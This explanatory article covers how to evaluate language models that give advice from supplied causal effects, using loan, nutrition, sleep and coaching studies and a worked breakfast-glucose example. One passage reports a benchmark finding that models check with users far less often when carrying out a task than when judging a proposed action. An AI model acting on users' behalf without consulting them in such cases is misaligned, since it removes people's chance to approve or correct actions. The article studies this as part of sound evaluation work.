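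True advice can fail when it leaves out the value to aim for. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) studied conventional programs that predict whether people will repay loans. One person was using 99% of their available credit. The program would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%, so "use less of your credit" was true advice, but a careful person could follow it too far and still be denied.

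### From a fact to an action

Lenders had this problem long before language models. They often explain a refusal with SHAP, a method that scores how much each fact contributed to a prediction. Cheon and colleagues applied it to a program for home-equity loans and listed the four highest-scoring facts for each refused applicant. In 77.3% of these lists, the applicant could not have reversed the decision by changing any one of the four facts alone.

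Only some of the ineffective advice was due to the method. Among the refused applicants, 41.0% could have succeeded by changing one fact, 36.8% needed to change at least two together, and 22.2% could not have succeeded whatever they changed. SHAP's lists included a single change that would have worked for 22.7% of refused applicants, just over half of the 41.0% who had one. Some of the other lists may have included changes that would have worked together, but the test didn't measure this.

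Official guidance can discourage lenders from giving enough reasons. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. In Arunkumar's cases with four or more reasons, the smallest sufficient change involved 4.5 facts on average, so a list of four would often have been too short. A refusal notice can still justify the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, distinguish this purpose from telling someone how to get a different decision.

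With facts such as citizenship or a permanent conviction held fixed, 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by anything the applicant could do. The useful answer in those cases is to tell applicants this, so they don't apply again for nothing. Arunkumar didn't measure whether models do this.

Even when the reasons given for a decision are complete, changing one fact can change others that affect the decision. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who needs a higher income to get a loan and finds a better-paid job. Changing jobs shortens their length of employment, which the lender also considers, so the lender may refuse them again.

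The side effects can also help. In an example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a lender approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. Their salary plus five times their savings is $200,000, but the rule requires $225,000. According to the rule alone, they need a $25,000 raise. But if they save 30% of any raise, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to their savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Even if a model's reading of the rule were perfect, advice based on the rule alone would be to seek a raise two and a half times as large as the applicant needs.

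Arunkumar's programs leave out effects of this kind, because they change the cited facts and hold everything else constant. They also give the decision with certainty, while the nutrient effects in a dietary adviser's prompt are estimates. The study is therefore strong evidence that models can stop at the first true reason, but weaker evidence about how often advice based on estimated effects will fail. The argument about independent reasons still applies wherever an outcome depends on a threshold. For example, if a person's breakfast and steroid medicine would each be enough to push their glucose above a fixed limit, correct advice about breakfast can still fail to keep it below that limit.

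## How to find the step that failed and measure its cost

A model that wrongly recommends meal A may have misread an effect, added the effects incorrectly, or calculated the right totals but picked the wrong meal. These errors can all produce the same recommendation, but they need different fixes. An evaluator who controls the numbers can find out which step failed and how much benefit was lost as a result.

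### Running the test

1. Write the reference model. For the breakfasts, this is the scoring formula and the list of meals. Create many problems of this kind with different effects and meals, so that the best meal isn't always the one with the least carbohydrate.
2. Put the reference model's exact effects in the prompt, along with their units, the amounts in each meal and the goal. Yang and Rahmani didn't do this in their glucose test.
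3. Ask for advice in ordinary language, in a new conversation each time, and keep the whole reply.
4. Convert the reply into one of the available actions, or mark it as unclear.
5. Use the reference model to calculate what the action would do, then work out the benefit recovered. Meal B gets 1, A gets about 0.25 and C gets −0.22.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure for questions about money. They had 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 of the responses. They built a simulation of jobs, wages, taxes and investment returns. For each year of a simulated person's life, they inserted that person's age, income and savings into one of the written requests and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into dollar amounts, and the simulation calculated the person's finances for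 the following year.

They compared the results with the respondents' real finances and with the best plan in the simulation. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while almost every simulated person who followed the advice had more than that by age 30. But when simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2 had them cut spending by a similar percentage, even if they had enough savings to avoid it. Under the best plan, their spending barely fell. An evaluator needs both comparisons, because advice can improve on what people do now and still be much worse than the best plan.

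The requests in that study described people's circumstances but didn't list causal effects, so the results measure the overall quality of the advice. To test whether a model misuses correct causal effects, the request has to include them.

The test also has to elicit advice in the form that users will receive. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when ten models would act on a user's behalf and when they would check with the user first. Every model checked less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Similarly, a model might rate meal B highest on a questionnaire but recommend something else in conversation.

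### Counting failures at each stage

To find the step that failed, the evaluator can require the model to restate the effects, score each meal, and name the lowest-scoring meal before it writes its advice. Suppose 200 trials give these results.

| Stage | Correct, out of those correct so far | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the effects | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Scores the meals | 160 of 190 | 84% |
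| Picks the best meal | 150 of 160 | 94% |
| States that choice faithfully in the advice | 135 of 150 | 90% |

The model gets every stage right in 135 of 200 trials, or 67.5%, which is the product of the four rates. No single stage's error rate looks very high, but together the errors affect almost a third of the trials.

Scoring is the weakest stage. If a program did the scoring perfectly and the success rates of the later stages stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to about 80%. Perfecting one of the other stages instead would raise it less, to 75% for stating the choice, 72% for choosing and 71% for restating.

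This way of counting assigns each failed trial to its first mistake, so it doesn't measure how well the model handles the later stages. An evaluator can measure that from the same replies by scoring each stage against the model's own previous answer. If a model misreads the fibre effect but adds up its wrong numbers correctly, the evaluator marks the addition as correct. Belief-conditional decision error applies this method by comparing a decision with the probability that the model stated.

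The number of failures at a stage doesn't show how much they reduced the benefit. Some mistakes still lead to meal B, and others lead to C. Suppose the 65 failed trials ended as follows, and each trial in which the person switches from the usual breakfast to B gives one unit of benefit.

| Stage of the first mistake | Trials | What the advice led to | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the effects | 10 | Meal C in all 10 | 12.2 |
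| Scoring the meals | 30 | Meal A in 15, meal B in 15 | 11.3 |
| Picking the best meal | 10 | Meal A in all 10 | 7.5 |
| Stating the choice | 15 | Advice too vague to follow, so no change | 15.0 |

The model loses 46 of 200 possible units, so it recovers 77% of the benefit on average. Scoring causes the most failures, but vague advice loses the most units. All the harm comes from misread effects, which cause only 10 of the 65 failures. The model recommends B in 150 trials but gets every step right in 135. A developer who wanted to prevent harm would start with how the model reads effects, while one who wanted the most correct trials would start with scoring.

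### When the questions change the answers

Asking for intermediate answers can help a model by showing it which steps to take. A model that might otherwise go straight from "fibre lowers glucose" to choosing meal A has to calculate four totals first.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) found a large effect of this kind in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, then said that one of the two had performed surgery. In half of the conversations, they had already asked what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The models almost always answered 0% for nurses. Claude put the chance that the person who operated was the doctor at exactly 100% in all 210 conversations where that question came earlier, compared with a median of 95% when it came at the end.

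By Bayes' rule, an answer of 0% for nurses implies 100% for the doctor. The early question therefore made Claude more consistent, so anyone who saw only those conversations would have overestimated how consistent it was without help.

Asking models more questions can also make their answers worse. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, models that had to give several weighted estimates instead of one almost always changed their probabilities after new evidence. But they moved in the wrong direction more often in all four set-ups, with the share rising from 5% to 11.3% in one of them.

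*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to a request changed one model's average probability of choosing an option by less than 0.0006. Those questions weren't steps towards the answer, so the result is a weak guide to how the questions in a stage test affect a model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that the influence of earlier answers can vary with the model, its release and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). An evaluator therefore has to check the model and prompt that people will use.

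A separate run of the same problems that asks only for advice shows whether the intermediate questions affect the result. Suppose the model recommends B in 150 of 200 trials with the questions and in 110 of 200 without them. The questions raised the rate from 55% to 75%, so the 84% for scoring describes how the model performs with help that users won't give it. If the two runs have similar success rates, the stage rates are probably a fair guide to how the model performs without the questions, although it could still be reaching its advice in a different way.

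Even when asking for an intermediate answer doesn't change the model's behavior, that answer is an imperfect measure of what the model uses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects, including screening for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpreted as the model's belief, could predict held-back answers. It ranked those answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. A stated intermediate answer is therefore better evidence about a strong model's decision than about a weak one's.

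### Changing an effect to see whether the advice follows

In an edit test, the evaluator changes one supplied effect, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the advice changes as it should. This requires no intermediate questions. If a model recommends B because low-carbohydrate breakfasts are usually good for glucose, it may keep recommending B after the edit makes another meal the better choice.

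The edit has to change the right answer. These are the scores under the original effects and three edits, with lower scores still better.

| Meal | Original | Fibre reversed to +6 | Carbohydrate reversed to −4 | Carbohydrate weakened to +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 144 | 192 | −216 | −13.5 |
| A | 113 | 257 | −287 | −62 |
| B | 18 | 102 | −142 | −52 |
| C | 172 | 292 | −308 | −38 |
| Best | B | B | C | A |

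Reversing the fibre effect leaves B as the best meal, so a model that ignores the numbers and keeps recommending B would pass. Reversing the carbohydrate effect makes C the best meal and B the worst, so the same model would fail by recommending the worst meal.

A model may fail that edit because it conflicts with prior knowledge that carbohydrate raises glucose, or because the model made an arithmetic mistake. The last column helps to separate these causes. It cuts the carbohydrate effect to 0.5, which makes A the best meal, but carbohydrate still raises glucose and fibre still lowers it, consistent with prior knowledge. A model that passes this edit and fails the reversal is probably relying on prior knowledge. If it fails both, it may not be using the sizes of the effects at all.

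The fibre edit is still a useful test of overreaction. A model told that fibre now raises glucose might switch its advice to the usual breakfast, which has the least fibre, and lose the benefit of B.

Pochampally's results show that a system can score relatively well on accuracy even if its decisions rarely change when the situation does. His benchmark has 156 short scenarios labelled by three computer-science students, including 48 pairs intended to differ in one feature, such as whether the user can undo a deletion. After seeing the scenarios, he wrote a three-line rule that only checked for certain words and phrases. It agreed with the students' majority label in 69.1% of cases, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (18.8%), while the models' decisions changed in 45.8% to 70.8% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students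 most often, yet raising the stakes never changed how often it acted.

Edits that change more than intended can mislead too. When Pochampally reviewed the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, he found that 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those 13 pairs, the effect of higher stakes fell from 41.7 percentage points to 12.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. Changing one number in a list of nutrient effects is cleaner, as long as no other sentence in the prompt still describes the old effect.

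An evaluator should count an edit as a success only if the model recommends the right meal both before and after it. A model that guesses among four meals would pass this test on about one pair in sixteen. A model that always recommends B would fail whenever the edit changes the right answer.

### Controls

Several other changes to the prompt help to narrow down the cause of a failure.

| Control | What changes | What a difference suggests |
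|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | "Nutrient 1" and "meal P" replace the real names | Prior knowledge was helping or interfering |
| Reordered options | The meals appear in a different order | Position in the list affects the advice |
| No effects | The prompt lists the meals but not the effects | The supplied effects change the advice |
| Totals supplied | The prompt gives each meal's correct score | The model was scoring the meals badly |
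| Best action supplied | The prompt names the best meal | The model was failing to find the best meal |

The control in which the model isn't given the effects is easy to forget. Suppose a model recommends B in 150 of 200 trials with the effects and in 120 of 200 without them. The 75% success rate overstates how much the effects helped, because they added only 15 percentage points to the 60% rate without them. This problem is likely with breakfasts, because a model can often choose the right meal from general health advice alone.

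The last two controls test stages without asking the model for intermediate answers. If supplying the totals raises success from 55% to 85%, scoring was probably the main problem. Gogleva and colleagues used a similar control in their gene experiments.

When the prompt names the best action, any remaining failures come from how the model states the advice or how the evaluator converts it. If the prompt names meal B and the evaluator records only 190 of 200 replies as meal B, we shouldn't expect the other controls to score much above 95%. Arunkumar's small models fell well short of 95% when the prompt supplied the smallest sufficient change.

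Reordering matters because prompts that seem equivalent can produce different choices. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by between 4.2 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 (GPT-OSS-20B). Balancing the order of the options brought every model's choices closer to the students' votes, although Gemini 3.6 Flash barely improved. For the breakfasts, each meal should appear equally often in each position.

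### Chance variation

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one answer per problem isn't enough. Pochampally asked each question five times. Depending on the model, all five answers matched in 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios.

The variation between repeated runs of the same prompt sets a noise floor, the amount of change that would appear even if an edit to the prompt had no effect. Suppose the recommended meal changes in 12 of 100 problems when the evaluator repeats the same prompt, and in 15 when the evaluator lists the meals in a new order. The new order may have had no effect. If the recommended meal changed in 60 problems instead, the new order almost certainly affected the recommendations.

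For belief distortion, Yamin and colleagues calculated the floor from the spread of repeated answers:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the standard deviation of answers to the same decision prompt, and σ_A is the standard deviation of individual answers to the prompt without costs, which are averaged over five runs. If both standard deviations are 5 percentage points, the floor is about 4.4 points, so an average shift of 4 points would be no evidence that the costs had changed the model's belief. Setting a model to always give its most likely answer would remove much of this noise, but users of commercial models often can't control that setting.

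The number of trials also matters. With 135 successes in 200 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 61% to 74%. If the trials are 20 problems repeated ten times each, the uncertainty about new problems is greater, because the model may make the same mistake on every repeat of a problem.

### Average loss and harm

A model can have a higher average score even though its advice sometimes does harm. Suppose one model always recommends meal A, which recovers 25% of the benefit and never makes anyone worse off. Another recommends B in 80% of trials and C in 20%. It recovers about 76% of the benefit, but its advice harms one person in five. Many people would reasonably prefer the second model for choosing breakfast, but it could be unacceptable for setting insulin doses.

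An evaluator should report the share of recommendations that do worse than no change alongside the average result, and should not, as ACED does, replace negative results with zero. Detecting rare harm requires many trials. If 1% of a model's recommendations are harmful, there is still a 13% chance that 200 trials will include none of them.

The rate also depends on whether it is counted per reply or per person. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, careers or relationships. A classifier checked every reply and blocked those it marked as harmful. Reviewers later judged that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, but 22 participants, or 0.96%, would have received at least one such reply without the filter. The risk per person was about ten times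 the risk per reply because each person received many replies.

### Turning advice into an action

The evaluator has to match a reply such as "go for something lighter, maybe the eggs" to one of the four meals before scoring it. Giving the model a menu of meals makes this easy but may change its answer. When Pochampally let models answer freely, he could assign a decision to 1,310 of 1,440 replies, or 91%. Unclear replies need their own category, because dropping them would overstate the performance of a model that is often too vague to follow.

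Many evaluators use a second model for the conversion, which can introduce its own errors. In Choukhmane and colleagues' example, GPT-5.2 advises a 26-year-old to invest perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay and to put $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. The second model converts this to $12,445 in diversified shares and $5,400 in bonds. The first figure is 20% of the person's after-tax income, not gross pay. The second is exactly twelve times $450, the midpoint of the range suggested for the fun account. If that is where the $5,400 came from, the simulation recorded money meant for spending as savings.

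Such errors may matter little on average, because Choukhmane and colleagues got similar advice when they skipped the conversion and gave GPT-5.2 the person's full financial details. The errors matter more when an evaluator wants to know why a particular recommendation failed.

A converter can also repair bad advice. Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, tested explanations of a program that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. GPT-4o wrote advice for 100 people who were predicted not to, based on examples of changes that would reverse the prediction. It then read the advice and changed each person's record. The program reversed its prediction for 72% to 93% of the changed records, depending on how the researchers prompted GPT-4o.

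This is a good way to test written advice, but the reader may be responsible for part of the success. In the printed example, the reader changed the person's education, occupation and type of employer at once. GPT-4o had probably also learned which kinds of people earn more, and 10% to 27% of its records matched ones in the public dataset. A control in which the reader never sees the advice would show how often the reader can reverse the prediction without it.

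People should check a sample of the conversions by hand. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a text-matching program to decide whether participants had named a relevant medical condition. The researchers checked the program on 200 cases and found two false matches and two missed ones, so its precision and recall were both 95.8%.

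Errors of this size barely change the measured rate of a common result but can greatly inflate that of a rare one. Suppose 1% of recommendations are harmful and the classifier wrongly marks 2% of the safe ones as harmful. The measured rate will be about 3%, and about two-thirds of the recommendations marked harmful will be safe. Reading every flagged reply, as the reviewers in Luettgau's trial did, removes these false alarms but doesn't find harmful replies that the classifier missed.

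### When people use the advice

A reference model can't show whether people would understand or follow the advice, so Choukhmane and colleagues describe their results as the effect of following advice, not of receiving it.

Bean and colleagues tested how well people use a model's medical knowledge. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each with enough detail to determine what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use. Participants chose what to do and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

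When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one.

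The transcripts help show which step failed when a person consults the model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when working alone. One reason was missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of what the model needed, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those 16.

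The next loss was larger. At most about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition included one in their final answer, even assuming that every correct answer came from the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants listed, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. An adviser that mentions meal B among several options could fail in the same way.

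A test that replaced the participants with language models would have missed most of this. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on each scenario didn't predict those of real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, while real people varied much more.

The trial used models from 2024, and its participants were imagining an illness. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer answers. Showing this would take another trial, because higher scores on medical exam questions didn't reliably go with better results for the participants in this one.

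In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, people talked with a language model about health, careers or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6% reported that they had followed its advice. This figure could be too high, since people may misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want. Giving the model personal information raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People also reported following more than 60% of the advice the researchers classed as high-stakes, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that users will filter out risky recommendations.

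By the follow-up, people who followed the advice had no advantage in well-being over a control group who had talked to the chatbot about hobbies. Participants who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the control group. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, the same kind of confounding that makes bananas look like a cause of migraines.

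The control group also helped check whether the advice harmed individuals. About 6% to 8% of participants in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. The rates were similar with and without personal advice, so the trial gives no sign that the advice made people worse. Without a control group, the advice might have looked responsible for these cases.

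The trial measured general well-being after one conversation, and the researchers had no reference model for identifying which advice should have worked, so these results don't show that good advice is useless. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice with poor justifications, so the quality of an explanation can affect whether people act on the advice.

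A trial with real users can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial in which a nutrition chatbot temporarily lost access to participants' food logs, and the researchers had to retrain the model that gave nutritional counselling. If people in such a trial don't eat better, we can't tell from the result alone whether the model misused causal effects, lacked data or gave advice that people ignored. A stage test of the same chatbot, with the food logs supplied, would show whether its recommendations were worth following.

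## Leaving the choice to a program and the wording to the model

If a stage test shows that a model scores the meals badly or picks the wrong one, a developer can use an ordinary program for those steps. The language model still reads the request and writes the reply, but a solver, a program that calculates which action is best, makes the choice. Scoring four breakfasts takes a few lines of code, and the code gives the same answer every time.

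For the breakfast question, the data could pass through the system like this.

| Step | Component | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Language model | Goal: lowest glucose score. Options: usual, A, B, C. Constraints: none |
| Look up the effects | Program | +4 per gram of carbohydrate, −6 per gram of fibre, −1 per gram of protein |
| Choose the action | Solver | Meal B, at 18 points. Usual breakfast: 144. Next best: A, at 113 |
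| Write the advice | Language model | A recommendation of meal B, with the reason |

The language model needs the reasons for the choice as well as the name of the winning meal, because otherwise it may make some up. The solver can supply these reasons. Compared with the usual breakfast, B has 25 g less carbohydrate, which removes 100 points. Its extra fibre removes 18 points and its extra protein removes 8.

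### Choosing first and checking afterwards

In Yang and Rahmani's nutrition system, by contrast, the model recommended a food before the system simulated its effect. How much such a check helps depends on what it compares the recommendation with. Suppose a model recommends B half the time, A 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. It recovers about 58% of the benefit on average. A check that rejects C and falls back on the usual breakfast raises this to only 60%, because A is better than the usual breakfast and passes every time. Rejecting A requires comparing it with B, and a program that has scored both can choose B without the model.

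Checking afterwards makes more sense when nobody can list the options in advance. A model can suggest a meal from whatever is in the person's fridge, and a program can then score it. The two designs also work well together if the model proposes twenty meals and the program picks the best.

I found no study that compares the two designs on the same problems, so the case for the solver rests mainly on this reasoning and on evidence that models make scoring mistakes.

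### Translating the request and the result

*LLM4Causal* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system with all of these steps, built by training a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on extra examples. The user uploads a data table and asks a question in ordinary words. The model turns the question into a short record of the problem type, dataset, treatment and outcome. Ordinary software then selects a statistical method, runs it and puts the result into a template sentence, which the model rewrites as a fuller answer.

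Only one of the five types of problem the system handles ends in a choice of action, which is the treatment level with the best expected outcome. The system answered 73% of these questions correctly, compared with 7% for ChatGPT, which wrote and ran its own code. Much of ChatGPT's trouble came from faulty code or missing software, so the gap doesn't measure causal reasoning alone.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the translation of the request separately, on 150 questions. GPT-4 Turbo identified the right type of problem in 69% of them and the right treatment in 60%. LLM4Causal scored 98% and 96%, but the test questions came from the same artificial process as its training examples, and real requests are messier.

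If this first step goes wrong often enough, a solver makes the advice worse. In the invented stage test, the model got everything right in 67.5% of trials, and it stated its choice faithfully in 90% of those where the choice was correct. If a solver took over all the steps before the wording, and the model always passed on the right problem, success would rise to 90%. If the model passed on the right problem only 69% of the time, success would fall to 62%. The break-even point is 75%. (The true figure is probably lower, since a model that chooses for itself can also misunderstand the request.)

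A wrong goal is hard to notice because the calculation that follows is exact. Someone who asks for a breakfast that won't leave them sleepy at eleven may care about a late drop in glucose, but the model might set the solver to minimize the two-hour rise. One precaution is to show the person the goal and constraints in plain words before the solver runs. As a similar precaution, Yamin and colleagues' routed system stops when a cost is missing.

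The wording can also be wrong. Experts found hallucinations in about 20% of LLM4Causal's explanations and 19% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Jiang and colleagues define hallucination broadly. It includes swapping the treatment and the outcome, which could reverse the advice, but also adding an unsupported comment about the method, which probably wouldn't change what anyone does. The rates are also approximate, because each model has identical results for two of the five problem types, which looks like a copying error.

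Those models are old, but in Arunkumar's more recent tests, some advice also failed even though the prompt had supplied the smallest sufficient change. With a solver, this kind of failure is easy to catch, because the program already has the right answer and only has to check that the reply recommends meal B in the right portion. The program can also print the recommendation and leave only the explanation to the model.

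### A sleep chatbot that learns from its suggestions

In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs*, Wang, Griffith and colleagues (2025) tried a design of this kind with real users. Their chatbot, HealthGuru, uses a contextual bandit to suggest activities that might improve sleep. This is a version of Schmied and colleagues' button game in which the best button depends on the circumstances. The buttons are activities such as walking, yoga and reading, the circumstances are the time of day, temperature and weather, and the reward is the next sleep score from a ring the person wears. As in the UCB method, the program adds a bonus for uncertainty to each activity's expected score and picks the activity with the highest total. A language model then words the suggestion, for example by turning "run" into a late-afternoon run that avoids the heat, and handles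 the rest of the conversation.

Unlike the breakfast solver, the bandit doesn't start with known effects and has to learn them. Its published update rule attributes the night's sleep to the suggested activity, with no term for whether the person did it. If someone ignored a suggestion to do yoga and slept well anyway, the rule would still attribute the good sleep to yoga. This is a weakness because participants followed a median of 48% of HealthGuru's recommendations.

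Sixteen people took part in the eight-week study. After 16 days of observation, they used HealthGuru for 20 days and a simpler chatbot for another 20, in an order that varied between participants. They slept 6.84 hours a night on average with HealthGuru and 6.48 with the simpler chatbot, a difference of 22 minutes (p = 0.027).

That is weak evidence of a real gain. Wang and colleagues compared eight measures from the ring, and six of them, including the overall sleep score, showed no significant difference. If the eight measures were independent and none truly differed, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in three. The paper also gives identical test statistics for sleep duration and the activity score, which may be an error. If the statistics for sleep are right, they fit a comparison of about 11 people instead of 16, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from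 roughly 3 to 40 minutes.

Even if the gain is real, the bandit may not have caused it, because the simpler chatbot lacked both the bandit and the motivational techniques that HealthGuru used in conversation, such as setting goals and giving encouragement. A third condition that kept these techniques but let the language model choose the activity would have separated the two effects. The study does show that people will use such a system for several weeks, and that they followed more of its advice than the simpler chatbot's (a median of 48% against 37%).

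### Simulating twelve weeks before writing the plan

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google Research, built a coaching system that simulates the results of changing a habit. They trained a forecasting model on wearable data from about 97,000 people to predict each week's physiology from the previous weeks and from three behaviours: steps, sleep and cardio exercise. For each person, the system simulates twelve weeks under many combinations of these behaviours and under no change at all. It summarises each result as a "health age", which converts measures such as resting heart rate and daily steps into years. It then ranks the combinations by

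score = projected reduction in health age / (1 + effort)

effort = sum of (change in each behaviour / the person's usual variation in it)²

Suppose someone's daily steps usually vary by about 1,000. Adding 1,000 steps a day has an effort of 1, and adding 2,000 has an effort of 4. If the simulation projects reductions of 1 year and 1.6 years, the scores are 0.5 and 0.32, so the smaller change ranks higher.

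The system passes up to three options to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model, which writes a twelve-week plan. The solver therefore narrows the choice but doesn't always make it. The options contain targets only for the three behaviours, and the prompt forbids goals such as "lower your resting heart rate", which nobody can do directly.

To test the plans, Lee and colleagues had the same language model write a second plan for each person from the same wearable history, without the health age or the simulations. A language model then scored 2,613 pairs of plans from 1 to 5 on each of twelve qualities. The plans based on simulations averaged 4.98 for causal understanding, compared with 3.76 for the others. For predicted health impact, the averages were 4.94 and 4.17.

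These scores don't show that anyone's health improved, because nobody followed the plans. They are also generous, because the main judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had written the plans, and its prompt presented the simulated projections as the truth. A plan that quoted those projections was bound to look well grounded.

Five lifestyle coaches, who didn't know which plan was which, preferred the plans based on simulations in 71.4% of 245 reviews, compared with 98.2% of the automated judge's votes. Much of the advantage came from contrasting the benefits of changing with the results of carrying on as before, which the other plans had no data for. The coaches said that 73.5% of the plans based on simulations made this contrast, compared with 5.7% of the others. Clinicians rated the physiological claims in the two sets about equally accurate.

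So the projections probably make a plan more persuasive, but the study doesn't show that a program should choose the plan. Showing that would require comparing the program with a language model that received every simulated result and chose a plan itself.

### A model that never sees the results

*AgentCBO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, gives the language model no part in the choice or the advice. It is designed for Bayesian optimisation, a method of finding good settings in few experiments when each one is expensive. The optimiser works better with a causal graph, which indicates which variables are worth changing, but often nobody knows the graph.

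The language model helps fill this gap. In one example, it judges with a confidence of 0.92 that the intensity of HIV treatment affects the amount of virus, rather than the reverse. The system combines many such judgements with statistical tests on observational data to build a graph. The optimiser then selects every experiment. The language model never receives the results of those experiments or the best value so far. This may be an advantage, since Akke and colleagues found that models overreact to the first few noisy results.

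The basic version of AgentCBO had a better average result than the same system without a language model on eight of ten benchmarks, tied on one and was slightly worse on one. Many of the differences were small. When opaque labels replaced the variable names and the prompt omitted the description of the subject, the results were as good or better on five of the ten benchmarks, so the model's knowledge of the subject can't explain all of its success.

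A wrong belief can still do damage, because the graph determines which combinations of variables the optimiser considers. AgentCBO therefore uses a fixed rule to decide whether a revised graph may replace the current one. Wei and colleagues tested the rule on one benchmark by giving the system a deliberately corrupted graph. The final result got worse in all ten runs without the rule, but in none of the runs with it.

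### When the solver has the wrong numbers

A solver treats the effects it receives as correct. A language model might advise against cereal with 30 g of added fibre powder, but a solver using the breakfast formula would recommend it. The solver needs explicit limits on what it may recommend.

Choosing the option with the best estimate also tends to select overestimates. Suppose ten meals are equally good, but the estimate for each is typically off by 20 points. The meal that looks best will, on average, look about 31 points better than it is. A reply that accurately quotes the solver's figure will therefore tend to overstate how good the meal is.

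The coaching system may have this problem. Clinicians thought it was too optimistic when it projected that some high-risk people would lower their health age by four to five years in twelve weeks. Lee and colleagues also caution that its projections are associations and may not be causal effects, because its forecasting model learned from ordinary records, not experiments. The system recommended more steps to some people who already walked a lot but slept too little.

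### How much flexibility to give up

People mention things in conversation that a solver doesn't take as input. The coaches pointed out that wearable data don't include work schedules or caring for relatives. HealthGuru's bandit doesn't receive information about illness, medication or work schedules, but its language model may adjust the activity the bandit suggests. When the chatbot suggested a walk to one user, the user said they were recovering from COVID, and it offered 15 to 30 minutes of gentle stretching and yoga instead. That was probably better advice, but it came from the language model rather than the bandit. A model with the same freedom could replace meal B with the wholegrain cereal.

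Sending what the person says back to the solver is a safer way to keep some of this flexibility. If meal B contains eggs and the person is allergic to them, the model adds the allergy to the constraints and the solver runs again, which gives meal A. If the person asks about a food that isn't on the list, the program can score it once it has the food's nutrients. The program will still lack numbers for some questions, such as how stretching affects someone with COVID. The model can then give general advice, as long as the reply makes clear that the calculation doesn't support it.

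The solver is worth using despite its restrictions when there are few possible actions, their effects are known and a mistake is dangerous, as with a dose of insulin. It helps less with a current frontier model that already does the arithmetic reliably, and a developer can measure how much by running the stage test with and without it. If someone asks how to sleep better during a stressful month at work, a solver that has only the weather and last night's sleep score leaves out most of what matters. A model that can ask about the rest may well give better advice.
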